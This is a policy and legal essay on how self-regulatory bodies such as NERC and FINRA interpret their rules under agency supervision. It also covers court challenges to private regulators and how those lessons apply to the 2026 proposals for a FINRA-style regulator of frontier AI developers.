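Duke Energy asked NERC two questions. The first was whether a list of examples in CIP-002 showed what utilities must include or only what they should consider. NERC said it was the latter, and FERC agreed. The second was whether a device is "essential" if a utility can use it to run a critical asset but doesn't have to. NERC answered that "essential" means inherent or necessary, so a device that was only useful, or even valuable, did not qualify.

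This is a natural reading of the word, but it creates a security gap. Suppose a control center has ten laptops, and an engineer can use any of them to operate the grid from home. None is necessary, because the control center could do without any one of them. Under NERC's reading, the utility could therefore leave all ten unprotected, even though an attacker needs only one to open circuit breakers.

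A draft of the interpretation went to a ballot that ended on 23 March 2012 and drew 33 sets of comments from about 58 companies, according to NERC (2012). Some of the companies that voted opposed the interpretation and warned that it would narrow the standard, but it passed. NERC's drafting team thought it was consistent with the standard's purpose, but acknowledged that these commenters might see it as restricting what they had understood the standard to cover.

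FERC remanded the interpretation on 21 March 2013 in its *Order on Interpretation of Reliability Standard* (2013). The order used the example of a laptop that connects over the internet to a utility's energy management system, the software for monitoring and controlling the grid. FERC reasoned that while someone is controlling the grid from that laptop, the laptop is necessary to what they are doing, even if they could have used another device. The example was realistic, since inspectors had already found a company that left such workstations and laptops off its list.

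FERC also quoted a 2010 guideline in which NERC had already explained what was wrong with the interpretation it later filed. In the guideline, NERC counted a device as essential if it was merely "capable of" the relevant kind of control, and told utilities to ignore redundancy because every spare device gives an attacker another way in.

The Manitoba Hydro case was also about redundancy, and there FERC accepted that one working channel was enough. The two decisions are consistent because a second channel reduces the harm from an accidental failure, while a second laptop makes a break-in easier. NERC's reading of "essential" would have been sensible in a standard about equipment that wears out.

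FERC's order doesn't mention the due weight it must give NERC's expertise. That may be because the dispute was mainly about what a word covered, and the technical evidence, including NERC's own guideline, supported FERC's reading. The remand also left Duke without the answer that nobody disputed, because NERC had put both answers to a single vote and FERC sent both back.

On the same day, FERC's *Order Remanding Proposed Interpretation of Reliability Standard CIP-006-4* (2013) remanded an interpretation of a standard on physical access to computers. Two months later, FERC proposed to remand a third interpretation, this one of a standard that gives companies 15 minutes to bring supply and demand back into balance after a sudden loss, such as the failure of a power station. NERC had interpreted how far it could penalize companies for missing the deadline when the loss was larger than the worst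 single failure they plan for. According to the Energy Bar Association, FERC objected that NERC was changing the standard rather than clarifying it.

### Guidance that FERC doesn't approve

The guideline that FERC quoted in the Duke case had never been through NERC's procedure for interpretations. If FERC was treating it as the test for "essential", the guideline had become binding without a vote. In April 2013, NERC asked FERC to confirm that neither the guideline nor the laptop example was a requirement. FERC confirmed this in June, explaining that both were illustrations and that only the language of a standard determines its meaning.

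This was the right answer, but it left utilities with a word that had no official interpretation, a rejected reading of it, and an example that didn't bind them. A cautious utility would have protected its laptops, and one that didn't could still have argued about the text, with little hope of persuading FERC.

NERC now has separate guidance for companies and for the staff who check their compliance. Industry experts write implementation guidance, which describes ways for companies to comply with a standard, and NERC decides whether to endorse it. Implementation guidance is often more useful than a formal interpretation, which can't approve a method of compliance. NERC's practice guides are for the compliance staff. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional entities, links to a practice guide on preparing for cold weather in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026).

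Neither endorsed guidance nor a practice guide can change a standard, under the principle FERC stated in 2013. A company that follows endorsed guidance can point out that NERC accepted the method, although an inspector may still find that the company applied it badly. A practice guide is a weaker defense, but it shows the company what the inspector is likely to ask.

Guidance also doesn't guarantee that inspectors in different regions will agree. NERC had difficulty keeping decisions consistent on exceptions to the cybersecurity standards, which a company could request if its equipment couldn't technically comply. In October 2010 FERC told NERC to let companies ask for reconsideration if they had received different decisions about the same type of equipment. NERC objected that only NERC should be able to ask, and FERC conceded that December, according to the Energy Bar Association. NERC could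 more easily spot inconsistencies because it could see decisions from every region, but a company with two contradictory decisions had a stronger reason to complain.

### Whether FERC's review was worth the delay

| Request | Time at NERC | Time at FERC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manitoba Hydro | 12 months | 17 months | FERC approved NERC's reading and dropped its own proposal |
| PacifiCorp | 10 months | 22 months | FERC approved NERC's reading and asked for more work on the danger |
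| Duke Energy | At least 19 months | 7 to 8 months | FERC remanded NERC's reading |

FERC took longest when it ended up agreeing with NERC. In the first two cases, it published a proposal, invited comments and changed its mind. In the Duke case, it decided on NERC's petition without publishing a proposal first, so NERC could respond to the laptop example only afterward. FERC probably got the Duke case right, but the PacifiCorp case shows why a supervisor should be careful about skipping the proposal. If FERC had imposed its first reading of TPL-002-0 without a proposal, it would have learned of the $24 billion estimate later.

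NERC also caused some of the delay. The industry finished voting on the Manitoba Hydro interpretation on 27 April 2009, but the board didn't approve it until 5 November, according to NERC's *Project 2008-18 Interpretation*. FERC could be quick when it had no objection. In August 2012 NERC filed an interpretation about vendors who get temporary access to a utility's protected computers, and FERC approved it in just over four months.

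NERC chose the less demanding reading for Manitoba Hydro, PacifiCorp and Duke, and for most of the inspectors' questions about PRC-005-1. The vendor interpretation was an exception, holding that all such access needs authorization and must meet the standard's requirements. The narrow readings could come from the board's rule against expanding a standard, or from voters having to pay for any broader reading. Both favor narrow readings, so these cases can't show which matters more. Either way, a supervisor reviewing NERC's work has more reason to look for duties that an interpretation has narrowed than for duties it has added.

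FERC's review clearly corrected a weak reading in one of these three cases. It was also useful in the PacifiCorp case, where FERC lost the argument about the text but got NERC to deal with the danger elsewhere. It achieved least in the Manitoba Hydro case, where NERC's interpretation was unchanged after 17 months of review, though FERC established that coordinators could get the information by asking for it.

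When FERC thinks NERC has read a standard correctly but the standard is too weak, it can approve the reading and order a better standard, as it did for reclosing relays under PRC-005-1. This avoids penalizing companies for past conduct and keeps the job of writing standards with NERC. But the weak standard stays in force until NERC replaces it, which can take a long time.

In March 2007, FERC told NERC to add the status of special protection systems to the information that companies share under TOP-005-1. NERC still hadn't done so in December 2010, when FERC proposed another order about the same systems. Also in 2007, FERC raised a problem with a footnote in the planning standards, and three years later it had to set NERC a deadline. NERC asked FERC to reconsider and to suspend the deadline. FERC refused both requests but allowed more time, and NERC filed its new text on 31 March 2011, four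 years after the original order.

Some orders worked better. The first cybersecurity standards included the phrases "reasonable business judgment" and "acceptance of risk", which let companies decide how much security was worth paying for. FERC ordered changes in January 2008, and NERC deleted both phrases from a version that took effect in April 2010. The new standard was worth the wait of more than two years because an interpretation could only have narrowed the phrases, not removed them.

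Accepting a narrow reading and ordering a new standard is therefore a sound compromise if the order has a deadline and addressing the danger can wait two years or more. It would have been a poor choice for Duke's question, because approval would have given every utility an official reason to leave its laptops unprotected in the meantime. The remand also left the gap open, but it didn't officially approve it. NERC had already filed a new set of cybersecurity standards, including a new CIP-002, in January 2013. FERC approved them that November in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013), eight months after the remand.

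## Court challenges to private regulators and what they require of the supervisor

The firms in *General Bond* and *Fiero* won by showing that NASD had skipped a step in its own procedure. Other challengers have argued more broadly that a private body can't hold some of these powers unless a government agency controls how it uses them. If they are right, the Constitution partly determines when a supervisor must approve an SRO's work, and Congress can't waive that part to make the process faster.

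### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far the federal government can hand its powers to private bodies. A private body may help run a federal program only if it works under an agency that has "authority and surveillance" over it. The doctrine comes mainly from two disputes about coal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The law in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) let the largest producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because some companies were regulating their competitors. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

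The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that makes service affordable, and a private company estimates how much the fund will need. The challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court replied that this didn't matter, as long as the estimates "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given." This standard is fairly strict about requiring the supervisor's approval before a decision takes effect, though it requires little scrutiny of what is approved.

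If the government controls an SRO too closely, a court may decide that the SRO is part of the government. The people who run it may then be officers of the United States, who must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes. The Supreme Court has twice treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as governmental, partly because the government controls its board. Challengers therefore tend to argue in the alternative that the SRO is private and has too little supervision, or that it is governmental and the wrong people appointed its leaders.

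### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a dealer, through an expedited proceeding. The SEC could have reviewed the expulsion only after it took effect. Nearly every firm that trades securities has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion amounts to removal from the industry, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explained.

Alpine sued, and a federal district court refused to stop FINRA, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued an injunction in July 2023. This surprised people who had considered the doctrine "dead to both academia and the courts", in the words of the Harvard Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024). FINRA told the court that Alpine's theory threatened dozens of other SROs and that Congress had delegated power to private organizations since early in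 the nation's history, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023).

In its full decision in November 2024, the D.C. Circuit granted Alpine limited relief, barring FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed FINRA's decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* notes that the court declined to halt the expedited proceeding itself. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, which the SEC can't undo afterward. FINRA can refund a fine that the SEC later cancels, but it can't restore a closed firm's customers and staff.

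In this preliminary decision, the court held only that Alpine was likely to win on this one point. It did not decide whether FINRA violates the Appointments Clause. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that the majority twice mentioned that FINRA was not enforcing any federal law or SEC regulation against Alpine, and takes this as a sign that a case under federal law might come out differently. An AI body might therefore be safer interpreting the industry's own rules than an act of Congress.

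Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. He objected that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, so FINRA acts alone until the SEC accepts an appeal. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* calls this ironic, because Walker had written earlier in the same case that the government controlled FINRA's activities "from start to finish". The two statements are hard to reconcile as descriptions of FINRA, though each supports one of the challengers' two alternative arguments.

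Chief Justice John Roberts refused to put the case on hold in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear it, which doesn't mean it endorsed the lower court's decision. According to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*, FINRA has in practice kept its structure, but the SEC must have a chance to review an expulsion before it takes effect.

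### The horse racing cases

In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and safety rules for thoroughbred racing, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its supervisor. Congress copied much of the arrangement from the Maloney Act but left out the SEC's power to change an SRO's rules. The FTC could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

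The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this made the private body superior to the agency. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Three appeals courts have agreed that the amendment fixed the rulemaking problem, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*.

NERC is probably safe from a similar challenge, even though FERC can't rewrite its standards either. The Fifth Circuit objected that the FTC couldn't second-guess the Authority's policies, but FERC can reject a NERC standard because it isn't in the public interest, and can order NERC to address the subject again.

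The appeals courts then divided over enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue. An administrative law judge and the FTC can each review a penalty afterward, but it takes effect at once unless one of them suspends it. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held for the second time that this arrangement is unconstitutional. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts with radar guns who stop drivers and issue tickets. Most people would say the club enforces the speed limit, even if the mayor can cancel a ticket.

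The opinion supports this with cases. A veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer for two weeks after the ban began. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. In another case, investigators questioned a woman and searched her barn and her mother's car, and the Authority fined her $55,000. She appealed but settled, so the FTC never ruled on the investigators' conduct. By June 2026 the Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings on its website, and the FTC can't have looked closely at many of them.

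The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the same law in 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The challengers had attacked the law as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. They failed because the Authority can't make a penalty final without the possibility of outside review. The court added that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to restrict investigations, or even to require the Authority to ask permission before enforcing anything.

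The Sixth Circuit thus considered what the FTC could choose to do, while the Fifth Circuit considered what the law requires it to do. Both courts were reconsidering earlier decisions that the Supreme Court had set aside in June 2025, with instructions to take account of *Consumers' Research*. That case gives each of them some support. The Supreme Court tolerated a passive supervisor, which helps the Authority, but it relied on nothing taking effect until the FCC acted, whereas the Authority's fines take effect before the FTC acts.

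Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government has asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. In the Oklahoma case, the government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) described the Authority as a body that proposes rules and "assist[s]" the FTC. Whether that description is accurate is roughly the point in dispute. A Texas racetrack company has filed a separate petition under the Appointments Clause. Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks petitions, gave it a 28 percent chance of being heard, compared with about 4 percent for a typical case. All three petitions were pending in September 2026.

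The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not automatically invalidate FINRA's enforcement powers. The SEC can investigate securities dealers itself and can take away FINRA's power to enforce a provision, whereas the court found that the horse racing law gives the FTC no comparable control over the Authority's cases. Still, FINRA opens most of its investigations without asking the SEC, and Judge Walker objected to this.

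### When an interpretation needs approval first

None of these rulings depended on an interpretation, but the Fifth Circuit discussed guidance in a footnote. The horse owners' associations had argued that the Authority could bypass the FTC by issuing guidance, for instance in letters to the industry. Duncan answered that the Authority had admitted its guidance would not have the force of law, that the act lets the FTC review guidance, and that the FTC can issue a rule to override any guidance it dislikes. So even the court that has been strictest about private enforcement did not require the supervisor to approve guidance in advance.

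The answer for an interpretation therefore depends mostly on what the SRO does with it:

| What the SRO does | Must the supervisor act first? |
|---|---|
| Publishes guidance that has no legal force | No, if the supervisor can review and override it |
| Announces a reading that adds a binding duty | Very likely, because it works as a rule |
| Fines a firm under its reading | The appeals courts disagree |
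| Expels a firm under its reading | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit |

FINRA could suggest in a notice that someone read 10 percent of a chatbot's emails to customers, as in the earlier example, and leave the SEC to object later. To make that figure a duty, FINRA would need the SEC's approval, as it also would under Rule 19b-4. If FINRA then tried to expel a firm for reading only 5 percent, the SEC would need a chance to decide whether FINRA's interpretation was correct before the firm closed.

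The SEC's faster filing route for interpretations and its automatic approval of filings when it misses a deadline both fit poorly with *Consumers' Research*. Either can make a text binding without anyone at the SEC having agreed to it. The likely defense is that the SEC could have stopped it. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument about horse racing rules that might take effect before the FTC could change them, though it left room for a challenge by someone actually harmed by such a gap. NERC's interpretations avoid the problem because FERC's silence never counts as approval, but this requirement can cause delays. The inspectors who asked about PRC-005-1 had to wait more than two years for FERC.

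As the settled horse racing case illustrates, later review also has a weakness, because a supervisor can correct a penalty only if someone appeals. It is even less likely to hear about a doubtful notice that every firm quietly follows. An SRO could make later review more reliable by sending the supervisor each piece of guidance on the day it appears.

### How much a court defers

Suppose an SRO picks one of two plausible readings of a rule. Its supervisor, respecting the SRO's expertise, asks only whether that reading is reasonable. A court then respects the supervisor's expertise and asks only whether the approval was reasonable. All three institutions have considered the question, but only the SRO has chosen between the two readings. The law professor Emily Hammond calls this "double deference."

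In electricity law, the first layer of deference is FERC's duty to give due weight to NERC's expertise. If a reliability coordinator had challenged FERC's approval of NERC's narrow reading of "degraded", FERC would probably have asked the court to trust its judgment, which was largely NERC's.

Courts have not always accepted this. In *General Bond*, the SEC agreed with NASD, but the Tenth Circuit still compared the notice with the rule for itself. Courts have had less reason to defer since 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. López-Bermúdez's *Between Contract and Command* explains that *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means. They would therefore decide a question like the one in *Fiero*, whether the Exchange Act lets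 FINRA sue to collect its fines, regardless of how FINRA and the SEC read the Act.

An SRO's own rules are harder to classify because they are not statutes and not quite agency regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official, and based on the agency's expertise and considered judgment. If courts treat SRO rules similarly, a supervisor that approves an interpretation in one sentence will get less deference than one that examines the evidence and answers the objections. Cursory approval might then make an SRO's reading constitutional without persuading a judge that it is correct.

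### A supervisor whom the president can dismiss

Defenders of SROs have often relied on the supervisor's independence from both politics and the industry. The Supreme Court removed much of that independence on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress can't restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it created many other commissions.

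Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* notes that the reasoning covers agencies that exercise executive power. These almost certainly include the SEC, FERC and the CFTC. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the majority gave the Federal Reserve as an example of an office that doesn't necessarily have such power. But a supervisor for AI developers would have trouble qualifying for the same treatment.

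The ruling mildly helps SROs under the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires an accountable public official above the private body. Roberts wrote that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if he can remove them, so the line of accountability from an SRO to the voters is now more direct.

Oversight is also easier to abuse when the president can dismiss the supervisor's commissioners. Suppose an SRO decides that the safeguards are not "robust" at a company whose chief executive is on good terms with the president. The president could dismiss commissioners until the agency rejected that reading, or could press for a harsher reading against a company he disliked. Vague words let the supervisor do either while appearing only to interpret. Published reasons and an appeal to a court would offer some protection, because a supervisor that read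 "robust" differently in March and June would have to explain the change.

The SRO might then become more independent than its supervisor, since the president doesn't appoint or dismiss the SRO's directors. Some people would welcome that independence as a safeguard, while others see it as the reason such bodies are unconstitutional.

### The dispute over an AI body

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, belongs to the second group. After several prominent people proposed a FINRA for frontier AI in 2026, Morgan (2026) replied in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The argument rests on the Appointments Clause, not on private nondelegation. Morgan argues that FINRA does executive work when it examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law, and that only properly appointed officers whom the president can remove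 may do that work. FINRA has no such officers. On this view, closer supervision by the SEC would not help, because people who are not such officers would still be doing the work.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim of this kind in the horse racing case. It held that the Authority is private under the Supreme Court's test for Amtrak, so the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to its directors. The racetrack company has asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling, and if the Court does, Morgan's argument becomes much stronger. FINRA can also point to its long history, but that is weaker support than it used to be, since the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* after 91 years.

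Congress could avoid Morgan's objection by having the president appoint an AI body's directors, with the Senate's consent and no protection from dismissal. The body would then be hard to tell apart from an ordinary agency, though it might still pay its engineers more. Ryan (2026), in *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy*, raises further objections about jury trials and the powers of judges, and changing how directors are appointed would not resolve them.

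Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more sympathetic. According to the abstract of his paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the government's lack of expertise and speed is a serious but incomplete argument for delegating to private experts. In an August article for the Cato Institute, he argued that courts will accept a private regulator with coercive powers only if the government supervises it closely, and that the resulting delays remove much of the reason for having a private body.

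Frazier proposes dividing the functions between private bodies and a federal agency. Private bodies could research, write standards, test models and audit companies with little interference. Decisions that compel disclosure, punish a company, suspend a model or exclude a developer from the market would either stay with the agency or take effect only after the agency had reviewed them promptly and independently. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews in advance and name the court that hears appeals.

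The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a reply published in September, accepts much of this but suggests that an AI body could begin as a voluntary one and learn what works. It points out that Congress did not generally require dealers to join an SRO until 1983. Compulsory membership would be the "constitutional hinge". A voluntary body that interprets "robust" for the six signatories of the September accord, but can't punish them for disagreeing, exercises very little government power and can't do much about a company that ignores its interpretation.

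The Cato argument is strongest for binding rules and weakest for everyday questions. The courts have not required approval for every answer an SRO gives, and where they do require it, under *Consumers' Research* the agency can give it quickly. But the agency may still be slow. The Authority sent its 2026 budget to the FTC in September 2025, and the FTC approved it 2–0 the following April, after intervening government shutdowns and three and a half months into the year it covered, according to the Daily Racing Form's *FTC approves 2026 HISA budget* (2026). If a budget that neither commissioner opposed can take seven months, a disputed interpretation could easily take longer, so Frazier's deadlines would have to bind the agency even when it is busy. But if an answer took effect automatically when the agency missed its deadline, nobody in government would have given the approval on which the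 Supreme Court relied.

An order to stop a model's release would be the hardest case. For the developer it resembles Alpine's expulsion, because a model held back for six months may be obsolete when the agency clears it. That favors review before the order takes effect. But a release can be irreversible too, particularly if anyone can download the model, so waiting for review could defeat the purpose of the order. Frazier suggests that Congress decide beforehand whether a company may deploy a model under interim safeguards while it appeals. Congress could also give the emergency power to the agency alone. The SRO would send its finding and evidence, and a federal official would sign the order the same day. This avoids the private nondelegation problem because the government itself is stopping the release.

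## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

Support for a "FINRA for AI" grew in the summer of 2026, while the US government was restricting frontier models case by case. In June, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of export controls. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Under an SRO, they could help write the rules and would be able to read them in advance.

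Mark Thomas (2026), a Harvard law student, had already proposed a FINRA-style body in April, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas's main concern was competition. A developer that tests for two extra months releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut its testing time. If the same rules bound every developer, none would lose ground by following them. Thomas worked out the details in July, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

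Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a policy paper from June, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab, proposed a similar standards body in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator like FINRA, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

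### How the four designs differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models for the government. Thomas would make it the supervisor.

| | Thomas's SRO, July version | FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Developers with a model above a computing threshold | Developers of frontier models, using the same threshold at first | Labs whose models reach benchmarks that the body sets | Not public |
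| Board | Two or three more independent members than industry members | Independent and industry members, in unstated numbers | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Funding | A charge on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Supervisor | An expanded CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but unnamed | SEC, according to Bloomberg |
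| New rules | The supervisor approves all of them and can write its own | The supervisor has a veto | Not specified | Not public |
| Enforcement | Examinations, sanctions and appeals | Annual audits and a statement before each major release | Voluntary review that later becomes a condition of release | Not public |

The computing threshold is 10^26 floating point operations (arithmetic steps) in training, which only a handful of models exceed. Thomas and Google both accept that this number measures a model's scale, not its capability, so both would replace it with a capability test. Thomas would have the supervisor set the test, Google would let either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology do it, and Hassabis would leave it to the standards body. Thomas's choice is the safest, because a body that sets its own threshold also decides who bears the cost of its rules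 and who votes on them. The established companies could lower the threshold to burden a startup, or raise it to spare one of their own cheaper models.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules of Thomas's SRO but could not vote or sit on its board. Chinese engineers would be very unlikely to get the security clearances needed to test another company's model for hacking or biological weapons capabilities. American companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, would answer directly to the supervisor. Hassabis would apply the tests to every frontier model, regardless of its origin or whether its weights are public.

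In April, Thomas wanted developers to pay fees to the SRO. By July he preferred a charge on the companies that supply computing power. They would pass it on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. Congress would set a minimum and maximum charge. Funding matters because Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than the government pays anyone.

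Thomas also changed the board, which in the April version had a seat for each company. In the July version, the companies elect a smaller group of industry members, which makes it harder for any one company to push a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks they should understand AI, have good judgment and be willing to challenge companies, but needn't be famous scientists. These qualities would also help them decide what "adequate" means.

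The designs also differ on who should supervise the body. Thomas rejects the SEC, which knows how to oversee an SRO but lacks the expertise and cleared staff to assess a model's biological or hacking risks. He would move CAISI's evaluation work out of the standards institute, which isn't a regulator, but keep it in the Commerce Department. Kahn says the Bessent plan gives the SEC a role because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That can't be the whole reason, since the CFTC, FERC and the FTC all supervise similar bodies.

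The supervisor Thomas proposes would combine the powers of FERC and the SEC. Like FERC, it could tell the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject, but the law would set a deadline. If the SRO's answer was inadequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself, as the SEC can. To stop a politicized agency from taking over the drafting, Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes.

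Under the April version, minor changes such as an updated test would take effect immediately, and the agency could suspend them afterward. In July, Thomas wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, and did not repeat this exception. Interpretations would have fit the exception well, so a developer with an urgent question might now wait longer for a binding answer.

Thomas's design describes enforcement in the most detail. Examiners would review how a developer selects data, trains models and monitors them after release. Every model would have to pass safety tests before use, even if only the developer's staff used it. The SRO would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would focus on major violations that might call for a large fine or the suspension of a model. Google proposes that the FARO "enforce" scientific measures of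 safety but lists no penalties. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and later require models to pass them before entering the US market. His body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough.

### Nobody to ask about a disputed word

None of the three published designs has a procedure for asking what a commitment means, and the Bessent plan has no public text to check. This omission is the biggest problem in Google's design, which depends heavily on commitments that developers write themselves. Each developer would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, matching safeguards, security practices and a plan for serious incidents. An outside auditor would assess each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework before releasing a materially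 new model. Audits against common standards would begin after the FARO adopted them.

Suppose two developers promise an expert review before "deployment", and both let thousands of employees use a new model for two months before the review. One auditor counts this as deployment and reports a violation, while the other thinks deployment begins with customers and reports nothing.

An auditor with nobody else to ask would probably ask the developer, which chose the word and is paying for the audit. An auditor worried about its reputation might instead insist on the stricter reading, or describe what happened without concluding whether the developer broke its promise. Since these are all respectable ways to do the job, the FARO would learn little from a clean report unless it also knew how the auditor had read the framework.

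Google's protections for the companies would make the problem harder to notice. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, such as model cards, which developers write to describe their own models. A developer could also fix problems before the auditor finalized the report. In this example, the easiest fix is to amend the framework so that "deployment" means release to customers, and Google sets no conditions for amendments. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality is reasonable for an audit that might help someone steal a model, but it would keep other developers and the public from learning how the auditor had interpreted "deployment". The FARO would have both reports, so it could see the contradiction and publish an answer, but Google doesn't ask it to do so.

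This is already a practical problem in California. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It registered its first auditors in September. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) asked what standard these auditors were supposed to apply.

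Thomas's proposal includes a procedure for disputes, but it starts with a suspected violation. If a developer contests the examiners' finding, the two sides try to settle, with an emphasis on fixing the problem. If they can't, the SRO holds a formal hearing, and the developer can appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. Hearings and appeals would eventually produce authoritative interpretations, but Thomas expects formal cases to be rare, and a settlement can end a dispute without anyone deciding what the rule meant. A developer that wanted to know what a rule meant before acting would have no equivalent of NERC's form or FINRA's interpretive letters.

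The committee of safety officers in Thomas's design could fill the gap. Each developer would appoint officers to the committee, which would have direct access to the SRO's board. Thomas wants the officers to warn the board about new risks, but they would also be the first to notice when two companies read a rule differently. The board could take their questions and publish its answers. The SRO would still be interpreting its own rules, so it could judge a developer's framework only if one of those rules required developers to follow their frameworks, as Google's design does.

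Hassabis relies more on tests than on promises, and a test with a pass mark leaves less to interpret. But his essay is ambiguous about when labs would have to share their models with the standards body. It says "up to 30 days before release." Read literally, this makes 30 days a maximum, so a lab could comply by sending its model two days before release. A week later, Kahn summarized the proposal as asking for models "at least 30 days" before release, which makes 30 days a minimum. Hassabis may have meant that the body could take up to 30 days to review a model. The difference hardly matters while the review is voluntary, but once the law required it, a developer would need to know which reading applied before setting a release date.

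The essay is also unclear about when the review would become mandatory. Hassabis writes that this would happen after the tests had proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that they had. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but said, in a response Kahn quoted, that the change to a mandatory system needed a clear and precise roadmap.

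*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, came closest to treating definitions as a separate job. It proposed that one institution define "safe" and "tested", another maintain the testing equipment and others evaluate the models. Industry could pay for the equipment but not for the definitions. This would protect the definitions from companies' financial influence, but the people who wrote them would still need a way to answer later questions about them.

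They also point out a difficulty that FINRA has never had, which is that a finding about a frontier model may itself be a national security secret. If the SRO judged a safeguard inadequate based on a classified test, it might be unable to explain why to other developers bound by the same term. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for cleared officials. An SRO could similarly publish what a term requires and restrict access to the evidence, but developers would sometimes have to follow an interpretation without knowing the reasons for it.

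### Whether the companies would control it

A body that the developers pay for, partly elect and supply with expertise might read every vague word in their favor. Thomas's main protection against this is an independent majority on the board, modeled on FINRA's board of 12 public members and 10 from industry.

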